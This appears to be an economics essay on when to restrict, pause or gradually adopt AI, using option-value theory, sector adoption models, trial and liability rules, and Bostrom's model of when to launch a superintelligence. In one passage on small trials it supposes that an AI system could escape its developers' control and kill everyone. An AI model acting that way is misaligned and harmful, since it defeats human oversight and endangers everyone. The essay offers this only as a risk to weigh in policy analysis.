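Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two option values were equivalent, but Mensink and Requate (2005) showed that they can differ. The 80 is what learning is worth to a government that has already decided to wait. The 70 is the net gain from waiting instead of deploying. Both lead to the same decision if the analyst uses them correctly, but the names make mistakes easy. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's handbook on cost-benefit analysis, uses that name for the equivalent of the 70.

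An agency should not add option value to its list of benefits as a separate item. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, agree with their critic A. Myrick Freeman that option value is a result of a properly structured analysis, not an input to one. An agency that has worked out what it would do after each possible discovery has already counted the option value, so adding it separately would count it twice.

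Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, applied the method to a mountainous part of Jalisco, Mexico, home to a wild perennial relative of corn that is immune to several major viruses. Breeders might use it to develop a perennial crop, but only if the land stayed wild. With partly invented figures, the expected future benefits were $3.1 billion from developing the land and only $0.8 billion from preserving it. The option value was still $328 million, so immediate development was justified only if its current benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that.

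Estimates of option value from real decisions are scarce and inconsistent. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value supported more conservation, but mattered less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to other countries. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the value of waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of what respondents would pay for the improvement. Neither result is much of a guide to AI, except in showing that an analyst has to calculate the option value of waiting and cannot assume that it is large.

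### Learning from waiting and learning from use

In the example, research reveals the truth whether or not anyone deploys the system. If only deployment revealed it, waiting would be worth 10, because the government would know no more next period than it does today, and deploying would be worth 20. The government should then deploy now, even though the possible loss is as large and as permanent as before.

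Freeman raised this objection to Arrow and Fisher's result in 1984, and J. R. Miller and F. Lad made the same point independently. Fisher and Hanemann accepted it in their 1985 paper, where they call learning from use "dependent" and learning by other means "independent". An oil company has to drill exploratory wells off the coast of California to find out whether there is enough oil to sell, but a biologist can study the medicinal properties of a wild plant without anyone clearing its habitat. Fisher and Hanemann thought that learning was independent in most decisions about wild land, because the main uncertainty was about what development would destroy.

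Even when learning requires use, it may not require full use. Suppose that the government runs a trial at one tenth of the scale, with one tenth of the first gain and one tenth of the possible loss, and that the trial reveals the truth. If the system is harmless, the government expands it and collects the full 100 in the next period. The trial is worth

$$1 + 0.9\times 100 - 0.1\times 80 = 83$$

That is far better than deploying everywhere at once and nearly as good as learning from research alone. A smaller trial would be better still if it revealed just as much. One at a hundredth of the scale would be worth 89.3.

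Freeman assumed that any amount of development, however small, would reveal everything. Fisher and Hanemann reply that the right amount depends on how quickly extra development stops producing extra information. A dangerous AI system might well pass a small trial, for instance if the danger appeared only when millions of people used the system or when it controlled something important. Let $d$ be the probability that the trial exposes a system that is in fact dangerous, and suppose that the government expands any system that passes. The one-tenth trial is then worth

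$$11 + 72d$$

With $d$ at 50%, the trial is worth 47. It beats full deployment as long as $d$ is above one eighth.

The trial also has to put less at risk than full deployment. This is plausible for a school tutor or a system that screens job applicants, and Acemoglu and Lensman's sector-by-sector adoption relies on it. It is much less plausible for a system that could escape its developers' control and kill everyone, because it might do so from a single data centre. If the small trial carried the same 10% chance of losing the whole 800, it would be worth only 11, less than deploying at once, and people would learn of the danger too late to act on it.

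AI policy involves both kinds of learning. Researchers can test in a closed laboratory whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon, but only widespread use will show how it affects wages or what children learn. This difference matters when a government chooses whether to restrict development or deployment. If the most useful evidence comes from laboratory tests of powerful models, a rule against releasing such models allows the tests to continue, while a rule against training them does not. But if training or testing such a model is dangerous, the laboratory work is also a kind of use, and the government has to count its risk.

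### When the restriction is hard to undo

The example assumes that the government can lift the restriction as soon as it learns that the system is safe. If the restriction might become permanent, waiting also closes off a choice. With a probability $h$ that nobody ever lifts it, waiting for full information is worth

$$90(1-h)$$

Waiting is still better than deploying now unless $h$ is above 78%, because full information is so valuable. A restriction that was certain to become permanent would be worth zero, whatever researchers later discovered. Chen's household can protect itself only by vetoing AI permanently, so its veto has no option value.

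Climate policy has the same problem. The OECD points out that it involves two opposed irreversibilities, since nobody can reverse the warming or recover the money spent on control measures. Charles Kolstad modelled the second in 1996 by assuming that a country could not quickly reduce its stock of pollution-control equipment if the damage turned out to be low. In such a model, the prospect of better information can be a reason to control less now. The sunk compliance equipment in OMB's 2003 circular is another example of spending that cannot be recovered.

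A restriction on AI could be hard to undo if research teams broke up, if a new agency came to depend on it, or if firms that had adapted to the rule lobbied to keep out newcomers. An expiry date would help somewhat, because the restriction would end unless somebody renewed it, but it would not bring back a research team or a lost lead over a rival country. The option argument favours whichever choice is easier to reverse, so an advocate of restriction has to show that restricting AI is easier to reverse than allowing it.

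### Why more information can justify less caution

Arrow and Fisher's result, that the prospect of learning can only strengthen the case for waiting, holds when the choice is all or nothing, as in the example, and the learning does not depend on deployment. But many decisions about AI are matters of degree, such as how widely to use a system this year. Michael Hanemann warned in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) that some of the conclusions change in such cases.

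Suppose a society can safely use a total of either 10 or 20 units of a technology over two years, with equal probability, and exceeding the limit would be catastrophic. If nobody will learn the limit in time, the society has to stay within 10 units, and it does best to use 5 each year. If researchers will announce the limit after the first year, the society no longer has to plan as if the limit were certainly 10. With log utility, the best amount to use in the first year rises from 5 units to about 6.1. The society should therefore be less cautious now because better information is coming, even though the harm would be permanent.

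Larry Epstein found a general test for such cases in 1980. It is based on how much an extra unit of use today will help or hurt later, and how that effect varies with what people believe by then. Information spreads those later beliefs out, so that people who would have remained unsure become more confident that the technology is safe or that it is dangerous. Expecting information is a reason to use less today if the extra unit does more harm on average when beliefs are spread out, and a reason to use more if it does less. Irreversibility is not directly part of the test, so knowing that a harm is permanent is not enough to determine whether to use less or more.

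*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) applies the test to a product that may turn out to be toxic, where the damage is proportional to accumulated use. It compares two societies with the same beliefs about the danger, only one of which expects scientists to learn more. That society can expect to be better off later, because it will adjust its use to the evidence, so it has less need to hold back today. But its later use will also vary more with the evidence, and people who dislike an uncertain future respond by holding back more today.

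Which effect wins depends on the shape of the utility function. The society should use less today only if its "prudence", which measures how strongly people save when their future becomes riskier, is more than twice its aversion to risk. For the utility formula that Jones uses, prudence is $(\gamma+1)/c$ and risk aversion is $\gamma/c$, so the condition is

$$\frac{\gamma+1}{c} > \frac{2\gamma}{c} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \gamma < 1$$

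With $\gamma$ at 1 the prospect of information makes no difference, and above 1 it leads to more use today. Jones's examples mostly have $\gamma$ between 1 and 3, which is on the less cautious side of the line. (The published estimates that Gollier and colleagues cite run from 0.1 to 100.)

These results leave out irreversibility. When Gollier and colleagues added the condition that nobody could remove the toxic product faster than it decayed, the case for caution became stronger. In a simulation with $\gamma$ at 0.5, they compared worthless later evidence with evidence good enough to shift even odds to 70:30. The better evidence reduced use today from 10 units to 4 without the condition and to less than 2 with it. With $\gamma$ at 2, the two effects worked against each other, and better evidence sometimes reduced use today and sometimes increased it.

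Economists disagree about how much this matters. Gollier and Treich (2012), in *Option Value and Precaution*, conclude that the advice to keep more flexibility when the future is more uncertain has a weak economic basis, because of these other effects. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the conditions in the 2000 paper are sufficient but not necessary for the irreversibility effect, and that the real exceptions are special cases of little practical importance. A later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, also finds that the effect holds widely, but not when people are very unwilling to trade consumption at one time for consumption at another. In the usual utility formula, that unwillingness is the same as a high $\gamma$, so this exception may not be such a special case.

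How these results apply to AI depends largely on whether the decision is a matter of degree. Publishing a model's weights is close to all or nothing, so the original result applies. The number of companies allowed to use an existing model while researchers study its effects is a matter of degree, and the prospect of better evidence could support wider use in the meantime. The toxic-product model is also a poor guide to extinction, because it treats damage as lost consumption that grows in proportion to use.

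### How much a wait has to reveal

Real research would rarely settle whether an AI system was safe. Suppose that researchers have a probability $d$ of exposing a dangerous system during the wait and never condemn a harmless one. Waiting is then worth

$$10 + 80d$$

Waiting beats deploying now, which is worth 20, if $d$ is above one eighth. A government therefore needs a reason to think that the research would catch a real danger more than one time in eight. This threshold is specific to the example and would be higher if waiting meant losing more benefits.

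Tests that reject harmless systems make waiting less valuable. If researchers catch 30% of dangerous systems but reject 20% of harmless ones, waiting is worth 16, and the government should deploy now. The risk that a restriction becomes permanent also matters more when research is weak. With $d$ at 25% and no false alarms, waiting is worth 30, and a one-in-three chance that nobody ever lifts the restriction is enough to cancel the advantage of waiting over deploying now.

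The option argument therefore supports a restriction mainly when it comes with a credible plan for learning something. Advocates of the restriction should be able to say which question the wait would answer, who would do the research, and which findings would end the restriction. The research also has to be worth its cost, which in the original example could reach 70 before deploying now became the better choice. If the first wait leaves the question open, advocates have to justify a second by what it is likely to add, so the best length of a pause has to be calculated separately.

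Waiting might be worthwhile even if it produces no information, because it postpones a danger or gives engineers time to make the system safer, but those benefits need their own evidence. Information is useful only if the government will act on it. If political pressure would force the government to approve the system whatever the researchers found, even perfect research would leave the wait worth 10.

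## Adopting AI gradually while learning about its harms

A government can also allow AI in some sectors and keep it out of others until people know more about its dangers. Several economists who study this approach start from Acemoglu and Lensman's model, which gives a rule for when each sector should adopt a technology that speeds up growth but may do lasting damage.

### Sectors that may be unable to switch back

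The model's economy consists of many small sectors, such as schools, banks and hospitals. Each sector can use an old technology, whose quality $Q_O$ grows at rate $g_O$, or a new one, whose quality $Q_N$ grows at a faster rate $g_N$. It produces $Q_O$ a year with the old technology and $\alpha Q_N$ with the new one, where $\alpha$ measures how well the new technology suits that sector.

If the new technology is harmful, a "disaster" will eventually reveal it, with a hazard rate of $\lambda$ a year. Acemoglu and Lensman have in mind disinformation that harms democracy, mass unemployment or AI-aided cyberattacks. From then on, any sector using the new technology suffers damage of $\delta Q_N$ a year. The damage grows with the technology's quality, $Q_N$, because a system that writes better prose is also better at writing propaganda. Sectors go back to the old technology if they can, but each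 has a probability $\eta$ of being stuck with the new one forever.

Society starts with a belief $\mu$, the probability that the technology is harmful. The belief falls as time passes without a disaster:

$$\dot{\mu} = -\lambda\mu(1-\mu)$$

The odds of harm shrink by the same proportion every quiet year. If $\lambda$ is 10%, a belief of 20% falls to 8.4% after ten quiet years and to 3.3% after twenty. The belief falls at this pace whether or not anyone uses the technology.

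### When a sector should switch

Before a disaster, a sector should use the new technology if

$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}-\frac{(\alpha-\delta)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

The left side is the extra output from a year of use. The right side is the expected loss. The chance that a disaster strikes this year is $\mu\lambda$, and $\eta$ is the chance that the sector then cannot switch back. The bracket is the cost of being stuck. It contains the present value of the old technology's output, which the sector gives up, and the present value of the damage beyond what the new technology produces. (The minus sign makes this a cost, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that $\delta$ is at least as large as $\alpha$.)

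Suppose the old technology has a quality of 1, the new one has a quality of 1.2, and $\alpha$ is 1, so switching raises output by 0.2 a year. The discount rate is 5%, and the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 4%. If the new technology is harmful, it causes a disaster with a hazard rate of 10% a year. Half of all sectors would then be stuck, and the damage factor $\delta$ is 1.5.

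A stuck sector loses old output worth 1/0.03, or about 33. It also suffers net damage of 0.6 a year, which grows at 4% and has a present value of 0.6/0.01, or 60. The total cost is about 93, and the sector should switch when

$$0.2 > \mu\times 0.10\times 0.5\times 93.3$$

The believed probability of disaster must therefore fall below about 4.3%. If it starts at 20%, this takes about 17 years when the quality gap stays at 1.2 to 1. If the gap widens as the growth rates imply, the gain from switching also rises, and the wait is just under 10 years.

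In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the technology's harms equally fast whatever the planner does, although the two describe gradual adoption as a way to learn more. The planner waits because the expected harm from a year of use currently outweighs the benefit, and that expected harm shrinks as the estimated probability of serious harm falls. Use becomes worthwhile first in sectors where the damage would be low, so the technology spreads from the safest sectors to the most dangerous, slowly at first and then faster.

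### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

If the new technology improved by only 3% a year, the present value of the net damage would be 30 instead of 60. The sector could then switch at a belief of 6.3%, after 13 years instead of 17.

| Growth of the new technology | Belief at which to switch, with a fixed gap | Wait with a fixed gap | Wait with a growing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6.3% | 13 years | 9 years |
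| 4% | 4.3% | 17 years | 10 years |
| 4.9% | 0.6% | 37 years | 24 years |

If a sector cannot escape the damage from a technology, growth makes that damage larger each year. Growth also reduces the loss from delaying adoption. When a technology improves at a rate just below the discount rate, most of its value lies far in the future, so starting a few years late gives up little of it.

Acemoglu and Lensman's example uses a discount rate of 4%, a hazard rate of 5% and damage factors from 1 to 5, and assumes the two technologies start out equally good. They set the initial probability of disaster at 20%, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the model also covers lesser disasters. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. The faster-improving technology gets its first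 users sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, because its advantage builds up more quickly. But adoption of the slower-improving one overtakes it after about 22 years, when about 7% of sectors have switched.

The result depends on the assumption that damage grows with capability. In their *Online Appendix*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) rerun the example with damage that stays at its starting level. Faster growth then speeds up adoption, and adoption is much quicker at both growth rates. Faster growth also speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that many of the feared dangers of AI grow with capability. This seems right for cyberattacks and propaganda but less obvious for harms such as pupils no longer doing their own homework.

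The result also depends on sectors being stuck permanently. If a stuck sector in the first example could return to the old technology after 20 years, the loss from being stuck would fall from 93 to about 26, and the sector could switch at a belief of 15%, after three years. Growth would hardly change this threshold, which is 16% when the new technology improves by 3%. Twenty years is a long time to be unable to replace a harmful technology, so the waits of several decades apply only to the few uses of AI that would be almost impossible to remove.

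### Why firms adopt too fast

A firm that decides for itself uses the same rule but counts only the damage it will bear. If the firm in the example bears damage of 1.1 instead of the full 1.5, it switches at a belief of 8.8%, after about 9 years instead of 17. A firm that bore none of the damage would switch immediately and continue after the disaster.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the gap by setting each firm's damage factor at the square root of society's. All sectors then finish switching after roughly 31 years with the slower technology and 40 with the faster one, which is still at least a decade too early.

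Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order. Disinformation made with AI might be a disaster for democracy but profitable for the social media companies that carry it, so one of the most dangerous sectors could be among the first to adopt it.

### Sector taxes, a uniform tax and sector bans

A separate tax for each sector can correct both the speed and the order. The right tax on each year of use before a disaster is the expected damage that the firm ignores:

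$$\tau_i = \mu\lambda\eta_i\,\frac{\delta_i-\gamma_i}{\rho-g_N}\,Q_N$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is the damage factor that firm $i$ bears itself. In the example with a fixed gap, the tax starts at 0.48 a year, more than twice the gain from switching. The tax falls to 0.10 by the time the belief has fallen to 4.3%, and the firm then switches exactly when it should. When quality grows, the tax eventually disappears only if $\lambda$ is greater than $g_N$, which means people gain confidence faster than the potential damage increases.

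To set such taxes, a regulator needs to know the damage in every sector. A uniform tax requires less information and can delay adoption, but it cannot change the order. It can achieve the best outcome only if the sectors that are most dangerous to society are also the most dangerous to their own firms. Suppose, with invented figures, that this is false for hospitals and social media:

| | Hospitals | Social media |
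|---|---|---|
| Damage factor for society | 1.5 | 3 |
| Damage factor for the firm | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Best time to switch | 17 years | 28 years |
| When firms would switch | 16 years | 9 years |

Under any uniform tax, social media companies switch to AI before hospitals do. A tax high enough to hold social media companies back for 28 years would delay hospitals even longer. A 28-year ban on AI in social media would work much better, because hospitals would switch only about a year too early.

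Acemoglu and Lensman use the term "regulatory sandbox", which usually means a supervised trial, for a policy that lets sectors below a chosen level of damage adopt AI immediately and makes the rest wait until a fixed date. They prove that some version of this policy is always better than leaving firms alone, provided that firms bear less than the full damage. It usually falls short of the optimum because it lets all the restricted sectors adopt on the same day, however different they are. Adding a uniform tax improves the results further.

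If the private and social orders of adoption are exactly opposite, the best uniform tax prevents every sector from adopting AI until a single date, then allows them all to adopt it. A general ban with an expiry date would have the same effect. Acemoglu and Lensman see their results as supporting the European Union's stricter rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as running critical infrastructure. They add that regulators should revise those rules as AI improves and evidence comes in.

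### When only use reveals the harm

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, objects to the assumption that people learn about AI's harms just as fast without using it. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024), he calls learning that doesn't depend on use "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing.

Gans's model has two periods. Each unit of AI use brings a benefit $b$ and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage $d$. A government chooses what share $x$ of the possible uses to allow in the first period. If AI is harmful, the government finds out before the second period with probability $x$. It therefore learns nothing unless it allows some use, and it is certain to learn whether AI is harmful only if it allows every use.

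If adoption is reversible, the government either adopts fully or not at all. Full adoption is worth

$$b-\mu d+\beta(1-\mu)b$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on the second period. The last term is the benefit of carrying on if AI proves harmless. With a benefit of 1, a damage of 3 and a weight of 0.9, a government that could not learn would allow AI only if the probability of harm was below 33%. A government that learns from use should allow it up to about 49%, because it can stop after one bad period.

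If adoption is irreversible, any use allowed in the first period must continue in the second. The best shares of first-period use follow from Gans's payoff equations, although some of the formulas printed in his January 2024 draft are not what those equations imply. In this example, research has a 50% chance of revealing that a harmful technology is harmful.

| Probability of harm | Can the government reverse adoption? | No learning | Learning from research | Learning from use |
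|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 35% | Yes | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 30% | No | 100% | 0% | 59% |
| 35% | No | 0% | 0% | 46% |

Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman most sharply when adoption is reversible and only use reveals the harm. When adoption is irreversible, learning makes an optimistic government more cautious in both kinds of model. A pessimistic government that can learn only from use should still allow some use, because otherwise it can't find out about the harm. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary on the website of the journal Economic Policy, goes too far in concluding that there is "no reason to delay" when people can learn only in the real world, because it leaves out the irreversible case.

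Gans accepts that laboratories can test drugs and physical products well, but argues that laboratory tests miss effects that arise when many people change their behaviour. A trial of an AI tutor might find that the tutor makes homework too easy, without showing how teaching would adapt over several years. His argument fits the harms he mostly has in mind, which involve jobs, schooling and misinformation. He sets aside the danger that AI concentrates power, because it is unclear that any amount of learning would help with that.

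Measures such as better cyber defences or support for displaced workers can reduce the damage from AI after it is adopted. If adoption is reversible, these measures weaken the case for speeding it up in order to learn, because the government has less need to learn quickly from use. If adoption is irreversible and the learning comes from research, they weaken the case for delay, because they make early use less dangerous.

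### Bans, taxes and liability when research continues

A companion paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024), compares policies for two rival designs of a technology, at least one of which has proved harmful. A ban on using the harmful design does better than a ban on researching it. Both bans steer researchers to the rival design, but the research ban leaves people using the harmful version that already exists. A tax equal to the known damage does at least as well as a ban on use, because firms can still adopt the design if it improves enough to outweigh the damage. In many cases, making firms pay for harm after it happens works better than restricting them in advance, because firms then also consider harms that nobody has yet confirmed.

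In the main version of the model, an advance raises a design's benefits while the damage stays the same, so research on a harmful design is valuable because one more improvement can make it worth using. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that damage grows in proportion to quality, the same improvement would increase the design's net harm. If benefits grow faster than damage, a ban on AI research is therefore much harder to justify than if the two grow in proportion.

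### Developers who are more optimistic than the regulator

Making developers pay for harm works less well if they do not expect to cause any. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a developer that thinks its system is safer than the rest of society does. The system may harm people who never use it, for example by increasing political polarisation or fraud. The developer can release it to everyone or test it on a limited number of users first, and can withdraw it later.

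A developer who is sure that its system is safe does not expect to pay damages, so the threat of liability does not change its plans. Limited liability weakens the threat further, since a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. The regulator could instead charge the developer in advance for the harm the regulator expects. But to lead the developer to the right decisions, the charge has to correct for the developer's optimism, which the regulator cannot observe. If the regulator asks, the developer has a reason to pretend to be pessimistic so that it pays less.

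A limit on the number of users avoids these problems. If society's expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, the regulator allows full release. Otherwise it caps the first release at the size of a useful trial and uses the results to decide whether to approve the system or withdraw it. The best size of the trial, up to a maximum of $\kappa$ users, is

$$\kappa\left(\frac{a\Lambda N}{\kappa}\right)^{1/(1-a)}$$

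Here $N$ is the population and $\kappa$ is the number of users at which the trial is certain to produce information. The exponent $a$, between 0 and 1, is lower when small trials reveal more. $\Lambda$ is the expected gain per person from a better-informed decision later, divided by the expected net cost of letting one more person use the system now. If $\kappa$ is a tenth of the population, $a$ is 0.5 and $\Lambda$ is 0.1, the trial should include 2.5% of the population and has an even chance of producing information. A developer for whom $\Lambda$ is 0.2 would choose a trial four times as large.

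In the first version of the paper, from November 2023, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither testing nor approval was enough, and recommended mandatory testing together with liability. Their 2026 model gives a larger role to disagreement about the risks, and in it testing followed by conditional approval achieves the best outcome without liability. They cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as an example of a company voluntarily running a limited trial.

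Their result assumes that the regulator can withdraw the system. For irreversible releases, they recommend allowing a system if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms and forbidding it otherwise, without a trial first. They reach this conclusion by giving the second period no weight, which removes any reason to learn. They dismiss trials too quickly, because a small irreversible release can still show whether to make a larger one. In Gans's example, a government that puts the probability of harm at 35% should allow 46% of uses for this reason.

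### A limit on the speed of adoption

Regulators rarely know whether a company will learn more from waiting or from use, or how much it already knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model both kinds of learning together. Some harms, such as a side effect that takes years to appear, can be discovered only through both widespread use and time. In the model, scaling up is irreversible, and the company is more willing than society to take risks, either because others bear much of the harm or because it captures more of the gains.

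One proposal is to cap how far a company may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose using only its own information, and updates it as evidence arrives. No other policy gives society a better worst-case outcome across all the ways the company might learn. In the worst case, the company knows nothing that the regulator does not and scales up as fast as the cap allows, so society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If a company that likes to gamble goes slower than the cap allows, it probably has information that makes caution worthwhile for everyone.

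A regulator also has no reason to abandon this policy later, whereas officials will want to lift a ban as soon as the technology looks profitable. But the theorem covers only the form of the rule. To choose the speed of adoption, a regulator still has to estimate the benefits, the harms and how fast it will learn about them.

### Risk neutrality and losses larger than output

Acemoglu and Lensman's planner is risk-neutral and cares only about total output minus damage. If extra consumption loses value as people get richer, this has two opposing effects. One is that later damage counts for less because it falls on richer people. With log utility and 2% consumption growth, the discount rate in the first example rises from 5% to 7%, the sector can switch at a belief of 10%, and the wait falls from 17 years to 8.

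But a disaster could also make people much poorer. Suppose every sector in the example has switched when disaster strikes, and half of them are stuck. Total output minus damage falls from 1.2 to 0.2. Because the damage grows faster than the old technology's output, after about 26 years it exceeds everything the economy produces. A risk-neutral planner ignores the fact that a unit of output matters more to people facing starvation. A planner who took this into account would limit how many sectors could switch at once, even if each passed its own test. Acemoglu and Lensman's rule has no such limit, because the decision in one sector never depends on how many others have switched.

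The assumption that years without a disaster are evidence of safety is also doubtful, because AI keeps changing. Ten years without a disaster from weak systems are little evidence about systems that can do far more. If each generation brings new dangers, the estimated probability of disaster should rise again with each one, and a sector that was right to adopt the last generation may have to wait before adopting the next.

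This framework is poorly suited to extinction. If each life is valued at $10 million, the deaths of all Americans would be a loss equal to about 113 years of US output. If using a new AI system everywhere raised output by 20% and a dangerous system had a 10% chance each year of killing everyone, the estimated probability that the system is dangerous would have to fall from 20% to about 1.8% before adoption. That would take 26 years at the model's rate of learning. But people's survival during those years would be evidence of safety only if the system were running, and running it could kill them.

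## How long a pause should last

When researchers cannot safely learn about an AI system by running it, they can still spend time making it safer before launch. If the system would have cured diseases, some people will die during the delay who would otherwise have lived. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is nearly 0.8% of everyone alive. If a safe AI would have prevented all those deaths, a year's delay has to cut the risk of extinction by nearly 0.8 percentage points to save as many lives as are lost during it. The calculation for the $600 billion delay left these deaths out and required a cut of only 0.018 percentage points.

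In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) models when people now alive should want someone to launch a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease who needs a dangerous operation. A better surgeon may become available later, but the patient may die of the disease first.

### Forty years against 1,400

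Bostrom begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left to live. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability $x$, it raises life expectancy when

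$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any $x$ below about 97%.

This claim is about an average: a 4% chance of 1,400 more years and a 96% chance of dying at once average out to 56 more years. Few people would take that gamble, and Bostrom has told a critic that the calculation isn't meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. The calculation also leaves out the option of launching later and gives no weight to people not yet born.

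The cutoff is much lower under less generous assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff would be 33%. If people discounted future years at 3% a year, the 1,400 years would have a present value of about 33 years and the 40 years about 18, so the cutoff would be 44%.

### The risk at which to launch

In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a yearly rate $m_0$ before the launch and $m_1$ after a successful one. He sets $m_0$ at 1/40, or 2.5%, and $m_1$ at 1/1400. The risk that the launch kills everyone starts at $p_0$, and safety research reduces it at a steady rate $r$ (here not the discount rate), so after $t$ years it is $p_0e^{-rt}$. A person's expected remaining life is then

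$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

The first term is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, multiplied by the chance of surviving it and by the 1,400 years that follow.

If the risk is 20% and falls at a rate of 10% a year, waiting another year cuts it by about 2 percentage points. That adds 28 years of life on average, and the person also lives through the year itself, so the total gain is 29 years. But the person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing an 80% chance of 1,400 years of life. That is an average loss of 28 years, so waiting is only just worthwhile.

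People should launch when the gain and the loss are equal. If $P$ is the current risk, this happens when

$$\frac{rP}{m_1}+1=\frac{m_0(1-P)}{m_1}$$

Solving for $P$ gives the risk at which to launch:

$$P^{*}=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

If the risk is already below $P^{*}$, people should launch at once. Otherwise they should wait for

$$t^{*}=\frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0}{P^{*}}$$

which is the formula in Bostrom's Appendix A. With $r$ at 10%, $P^{*}$ is 19.4%, and a risk that starts at 20% reaches it in 0.3 years. With $r$ at 30%, $P^{*}$ is 7.5% and the wait is 3.3 years.

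Bostrom's table gives 8.1 months for a 20% risk and 10% progress because 10% progress there means that the risk is exactly 10% lower after each year, which makes $r$ about 10.5%. The formula reproduces the rest of the table except for one misprint. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the wait should be 31.4 years instead of 14.3, as a reader pointed out in the comments on the web version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

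### Why slow and fast progress both favour an early launch

With a starting risk of 20%, the wait is longest at a middling rate of progress.

| Rate at which the risk falls | Risk at which to launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | none |
| 10% | 19.4% | 0.3 years |
| 30% | 7.5% | 3.3 years |
| 69% (the risk halves each year) | 3.4% | 2.6 years |
| 230% (the risk falls by 90% each year) | 1.0% | 1.3 years |

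If research progresses slowly, another year of it lowers the risk from AI by less than people's chance of dying that year. With no progress at all, the highest acceptable risk is $1-m_1/m_0$, the same 97% as in the simple test. If progress is fast, people should wait until the risk is much lower, but that won't take long.

If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is at most about 3.3 years, whatever the rate of progress. The maximum is about nine months for a starting risk of 5% and about 9.6 years for 50%. Waits of several decades are best only if the risk starts very high and falls slowly. For example, the best wait is 35.5 years if the risk starts at 99% and progress is 1% a year.

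### A death rate three times too high

These waits are too short, because the model overstates how many people die during a pause. A yearly death rate of 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. Bostrom chose the rate to match a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. But real death rates rise with age, so most people now alive are much more likely to die several decades from now than in the next few years.

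The timing rule still works if $m_0$ is the actual death rate at the time of the decision. At today's rate of nearly 0.8%, and with the launch risk falling at 10% a year, people should launch once the risk reaches about 6%. That threshold rises a little as the people now alive get older. If the risk starts at 20%, the wait is roughly ten years instead of four months.

This correction matters most for short pauses, which Bostrom favours. It doesn't affect the 97% figure, which depends only on total life expectancy.

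### Discounting, better lives and the value of extra years

Bostrom adds three refinements to the basic model, one at a time. The waits below are his figures for a risk that falls by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after the launch also twice as good | none | 6.7 years |
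| Extra years also worth less as life gets longer | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the promised years are centuries away, while the danger of the launch is immediate. It adds $\rho$ to the bottom of the timing rule:

$$P^{*}=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+\rho+r}$$

Discounting affects the length of the pause most when safety progress is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, people who don't discount the future should launch at once, but people with a 3% discount rate should wait 29 years.

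If life after the launch is much better, impatience shortens the wait instead of lengthening it, because people want the better life sooner. When that life is twice as good and the risk is 50%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7. But at a 3% discount rate and 10% progress, people should wait if the risk is above about 34%, even for an infinitely good life, because waiting improves their chances of getting it.

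Assuming the actual death rate, a 3% discount rate and life twice as good afterwards, a pause at a 20% risk should last about two years instead of none. The main drawback of delay is then that it postpones a better life, and deaths during the pause matter less.

The last row allows for people who value their next ten years more than ten extra years at the end of a very long life. Bostrom measures this preference with a curvature of 0.26, taken from health studies. That figure is probably too low for a gamble with everyone's life. He says few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. A person with a curvature of 0.26 would also refuse it, but would accept the same bet if the chance of death were just under 40%. Anyone who finds that reckless should want a longer pause than the table gives.

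### A short pause just before deployment

Safety research may go much faster once a finished system exists, because researchers can test it directly and use it in their work. Bostrom therefore separates the years until superintelligence is technically possible from any deliberate pause between that point and full deployment. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause and at 25% a year for the next year. After that it falls at 5% or 10% a year for five years, and then at 2% a year.

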